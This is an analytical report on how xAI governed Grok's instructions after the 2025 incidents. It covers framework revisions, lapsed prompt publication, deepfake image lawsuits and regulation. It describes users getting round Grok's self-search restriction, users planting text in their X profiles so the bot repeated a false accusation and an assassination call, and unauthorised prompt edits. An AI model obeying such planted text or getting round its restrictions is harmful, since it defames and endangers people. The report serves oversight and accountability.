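When the cause of an accident recurs, Leveson suggests in *Engineering a Safer World* asking whether the earlier fix failed, whether it worked until the organisation drifted back to its old practices, or whether the first investigation missed a factor. By July 2025 xAI had said it would tighten the review of prompt edits, but had missed that a code update could also introduce instructions. Drift takes longer to show, and the seventeen months after the July incident provide some evidence of it.

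### What xAI put in writing

xAI made its first repairs within days of the bot's return, when it added the lines to Grok 4's prompts about its identity and Musk's opinions and published them on GitHub. Willison (2025) records that it later added "even when asked" to the instruction not to search X or the web about Grok itself, presumably because users had got round the first wording by telling Grok to search.

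xAI published these changes, as it had promised in May, so anyone could read both the first fix and the later correction to it. The changes also show that xAI was still learning what a sentence in the prompt did by trying it on the live product. The new lines changed Grok's answers about itself but not the process by which changes reach the bot.

On 20 August, xAI (2025) updated its more general Risk Management Framework. The framework focuses on malicious use and loss of control over an AI system, especially requests that could lead to more than a hundred deaths or a billion dollars of damage. It lists system prompts among its safeguards because they carry "high priority instructions" to refuse criminal requests. It doesn't discuss cases where the instructions themselves are the hazard, as they were in May and, by xAI's own account, in July.

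The framework's numerical release conditions would not have helped either. A model must answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares its answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. Staff run such tests on a model, and one that had passed both could still have praised Hitler once the old instructions were in its context.

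xAI gives the reply bot as its example of real-world monitoring. It writes that it observes the public's exchanges with Grok and responds rapidly, and calls this an "accelerant" for finding and reducing risks. Six weeks earlier, under the same arrangement, xAI had taken at least three hours to turn the bot off after staff first noticed bad replies.

xAI (2025) revised the document on 30 December to comply with a new Californian law on advanced AI, and xAI (2026) issued another version that took effect on 30 June 2026. The table compares them on the points that matter for the two incidents.

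| | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Staff watch Grok's public replies on X | Adds automatic alerts and a watch on public comments | Adds warnings from employees and reports from outside parties |
| When xAI reviews its rules or the risks | As circumstances change | Also before major new capabilities and after incidents | At least yearly; possibly after a new model, a serious incident or a riskier use |
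| Shutting a system down | Possible if it would otherwise make a catastrophe more likely | The same | Possible if it would otherwise make "a risk" more likely |
| Study after an incident | Optional | Optional | Optional, though xAI undertakes to investigate causes |
| Publication | Possible for test results and some other matters, not including prompts | The same | No section on publication |
| Review of prompt changes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

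The June version's wording on shutdowns is an improvement because it could cover a case like the July 2025 shutdown. The Californian law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars of damage. The antisemitic replies fell far below that threshold, so the July shutdown was outside the two earlier versions of xAI's framework. The June version still only permits a shutdown, and it does not identify who may order one in the middle of the night.

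The June version also comes closer to addressing the problem that arose in May. In it, xAI commits to writing down which people its security measures must guard against, including "insider threats", and to giving staff no more access than their work requires. Someone who changes a live prompt without permission is an insider threat in the ordinary sense. But the measures xAI describes alongside these commitments, such as encrypting the model's weights and watching for unauthorised transfers, mostly protect against theft, so it is unclear whether the company had prompts in mind.

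The last row of the table supports only limited conclusions, because companies write these frameworks mainly about catastrophes and xAI may have a strict but unpublished procedure for prompts and code. The company's only public commitments on the subject are still the short statements it posted after each incident. In the two earlier versions, xAI wrote that a study after an incident would look at "systemic factors (for example, safety culture)", which is very close to what CAST investigators do, but no such study of the May or July incident is public.

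### The public prompt files after November 2025

Outsiders can check one of xAI's May promises, to publish its prompts. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that xAI's GitHub repository held prompts for Grok 4, Grok 3, the reply bot and a feature that explains posts on X. It also held the text that xAI puts in front of requests from other companies' software. The institute recorded that xAI had committed to keeping the files up to date.

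The updates stopped that same month. As of September 2026, xAI's own list of its repositories gave 18 November 2025 as the date of the last change to the prompt files. Staff had not abandoned the site, because the list shows changes to other projects as late as 10 September 2026. Meanwhile the company kept releasing models. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) dates Grok 4.6 to 12 August, only a month after the previous flagship. (The headline uses the name that the company took in July 2026, after SpaceX had bought it. By November it was calling itself SpaceX Super Intelligence. "xAI" is used here throughout.)

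xAI has probably changed Grok's prompts since it last updated the public files, which would mean the files no longer match the deployed bot. The company altered one prompt three times in a single week of July 2025, and a new model often needs new instructions. Outsiders cannot settle the question by asking Grok, because its accounts of its own instructions have been unreliable.

The institute's judgement in November 2025 was more favourable than Willison's in April 2026 because the files were five months old by then.

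xAI did publish one newer set of instructions. In July 2026 it released the code of Grok Build, its assistant for programmers, and Willison found the system prompt among some 844,000 lines. The company had put everything online in one step, so a reader could see the current wording but none of the changes that had led to it. For somebody trying to check how a company handles changes, the history is the useful part.

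This looks like drift in Leveson's sense. Publication of the prompts worked for about six months and then lapsed, which can easily happen to a control that relies on copying by hand. In 2026, users could no longer look up whether Grok was still instructed to distrust the media.

### Later incidents

Grok caused at least two more scandals in this period, and neither began with an unauthorised edit to its prompt. Only some of what went wrong is relevant to the diagnosis that the 2025 incidents were failures to control change.

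In the winter of 2025 to 2026, people used Grok to make fake sexualised pictures of real women and, researchers warned, of people who appeared to be children. According to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia, described in Rankin's Associated Press report *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (2026), Grok's tools for making and editing images reached all users in December, and by January there was a global backlash. xAI says that "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool and that it promptly tightened the protections. The episode fits better as a feature released without adequate tests, or despite their results, than as a case of hostile input, because requests to undress people in photographs are predictable for a public image editor, and Virginia argues that most major developers had designed their products to refuse them. New Mexico, which has also sued, alleges that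 employees, testers and users had repeatedly warned the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026). The state's announcement does not date the warnings, but if the allegation is true and they came before the release, the tests had found the problem and somebody overruled them.

Instructions did play a part. Virginia's lawyers quote xAI's published system prompts, which told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily imply that somebody is underage. xAI had evidently approved these lines. If they came from the GitHub files, they were public by 18 November, before the image tools reached everyone. The episode therefore bears on the weakness that the July incident had exposed, that approved instructions still need to be tested on the requests they make more likely.

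xAI limited image generation and editing to paying users. Virginia alleges that this "simply made that generation profitable", and that users could still produce such images through a separate app and website after the company announced new limits in January. If Virginia is right, xAI closed the route that had caused the trouble and left similar ones open, as it had after May 2025.

In August 2026 the reply bot posted a false accusation that Musk watched child abuse material, and a call for his assassination. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026) dates the posts to Tuesday, 11 August. Users had put the words in their own X profiles and then asked Grok to repeat what the profiles contained. This was hostile input, similar to the haiku trick of February 2025. Grok attributed the posts to a "prompt-injection glitch", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection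 Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). As in 2025, the bot's explanation is not a statement from the company. Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that a model will read, and the term fits only loosely here, because the users made their request openly and did not need to hide an instruction in their profiles.

A change at xAI may have made this possible, for example if the company had recently begun to give the bot profile text. There is no sign of such a change, and the ability was not new in Grok generally. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* reproduces a prompt that one version displayed in July 2025. That prompt already listed answering questions about user profiles among Grok's abilities.

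The August 2026 replies are evidence about the last check, between the model and publication, but not about whether xAI now reviews its prompt edits. Software that compares the fixed part of the assembled context with the approved prompt would have found nothing wrong, since a profile is one of the parts that should vary. A filter on the finished reply had a much better chance, because a call in capital letters to assassinate a named person is far easier to catch than the insinuations of July 2025. xAI announced that month that it would block hate speech before Grok posted. Either the measure had lapsed by August 2026, or it covered hate speech and little else.

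No report from these seventeen months describes another unreviewed edit to Grok's instructions or another return of old ones, which is modest evidence that the repairs to the release process held. An outbreak like the one in July 2025 would be almost impossible to hide, because users copy shocking replies within minutes. A slight political slant in a new line of the instructions would be much easier to miss, and after November 2025 outsiders had no current file to check.

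### Regulators and courts

The images drew a far stronger response from the authorities than the political replies had. In January 2026 Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans, and other governments said they were opening or widening investigations. California's attorney general announced an inquiry on 14 January (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images*, 2026). The attorneys general of more than 25 American states and territories sent the company a joint letter.

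Their letter made four demands, listed in the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI*. xAI was to explain how it would make Grok incapable of producing such images, remove the existing ones, act against the users who had made them, and let people on X decide whether Grok may edit their content. All four concern Grok's output or its users, not how the company changes Grok's instructions or tests features before releasing them.

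Private suits made similar claims. In one, Ashley St. Clair alleged that Grok had undressed her in photographs at users' request, including pictures of her at 14. xAI then sued her for $75,000, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring any dispute in Tarrant County, Texas, according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ.

Virginia and Oregon filed separate but similar suits under their consumer protection laws on 23 November 2026, against defendants including SpaceX, X and the AI company. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, the surrender of profits, and an order against further violations. New Mexico sued Musk personally, as well as his companies, on 1 December. It wants $5,000 for each wilful violation, the surrender of profits, and steps to end what it calls a public nuisance. The Express Tribune's *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026)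 (the headline omits "New") reports that eight other states had taken legal action against AI platforms over child safety. Musk had said in January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. By 3 December no court had issued an order in the New Mexico case, and the claims in all these suits are still allegations.

None of the remedies reported from these cases controls changes to instructions. The nuisance order New Mexico wants could in principle include such a control, as the SEC's settlement with Knight Capital brought in an outside consultant to review the firm's software, but nothing suggests that the state plans this.

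The legal theory may matter more than the remedies. Virginia mainly argues that the companies told consumers they had safeguards that they lacked or did not enforce. The same argument could apply to xAI's May 2025 promises to review and publish prompt changes. If a court accepts that a false statement about safeguards deceives consumers, a company that stops keeping such a promise takes a legal risk, even where no law required the safeguard. A state would still have to show that consumers relied on the promise or were harmed by it, which is harder with a prompt file than with pictures of real people.

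The most relevant rule is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to the passage reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, companies that sign the code must include the system prompt in their report on a model. xAI's framework of June 2026 takes its four main categories of risk from the same code. But if a bot's instructions can change three times in a week, the prompt in the report will soon be out of date.

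xAI would probably resist any American attempt to regulate instructions directly. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) asked a federal court to block a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems. PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* summarises xAI's argument that the duty to reduce discrimination would force the company to change how it develops Grok, at the expense of its truth-seeking mission. As evidence of how it instructs Grok, xAI cited its public prompts for Grok 4.1, which include the July 2025 line about ignoring users' format demands.

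That objection applies to a law that would influence what xAI tells its model. A procedural rule would let xAI choose the wording and require only that a second person approve it, that staff test it, and that the company keep a log of which text was live at any moment. The constitutional argument against such a rule looks weaker, though requiring xAI to publish the log would revive part of it.
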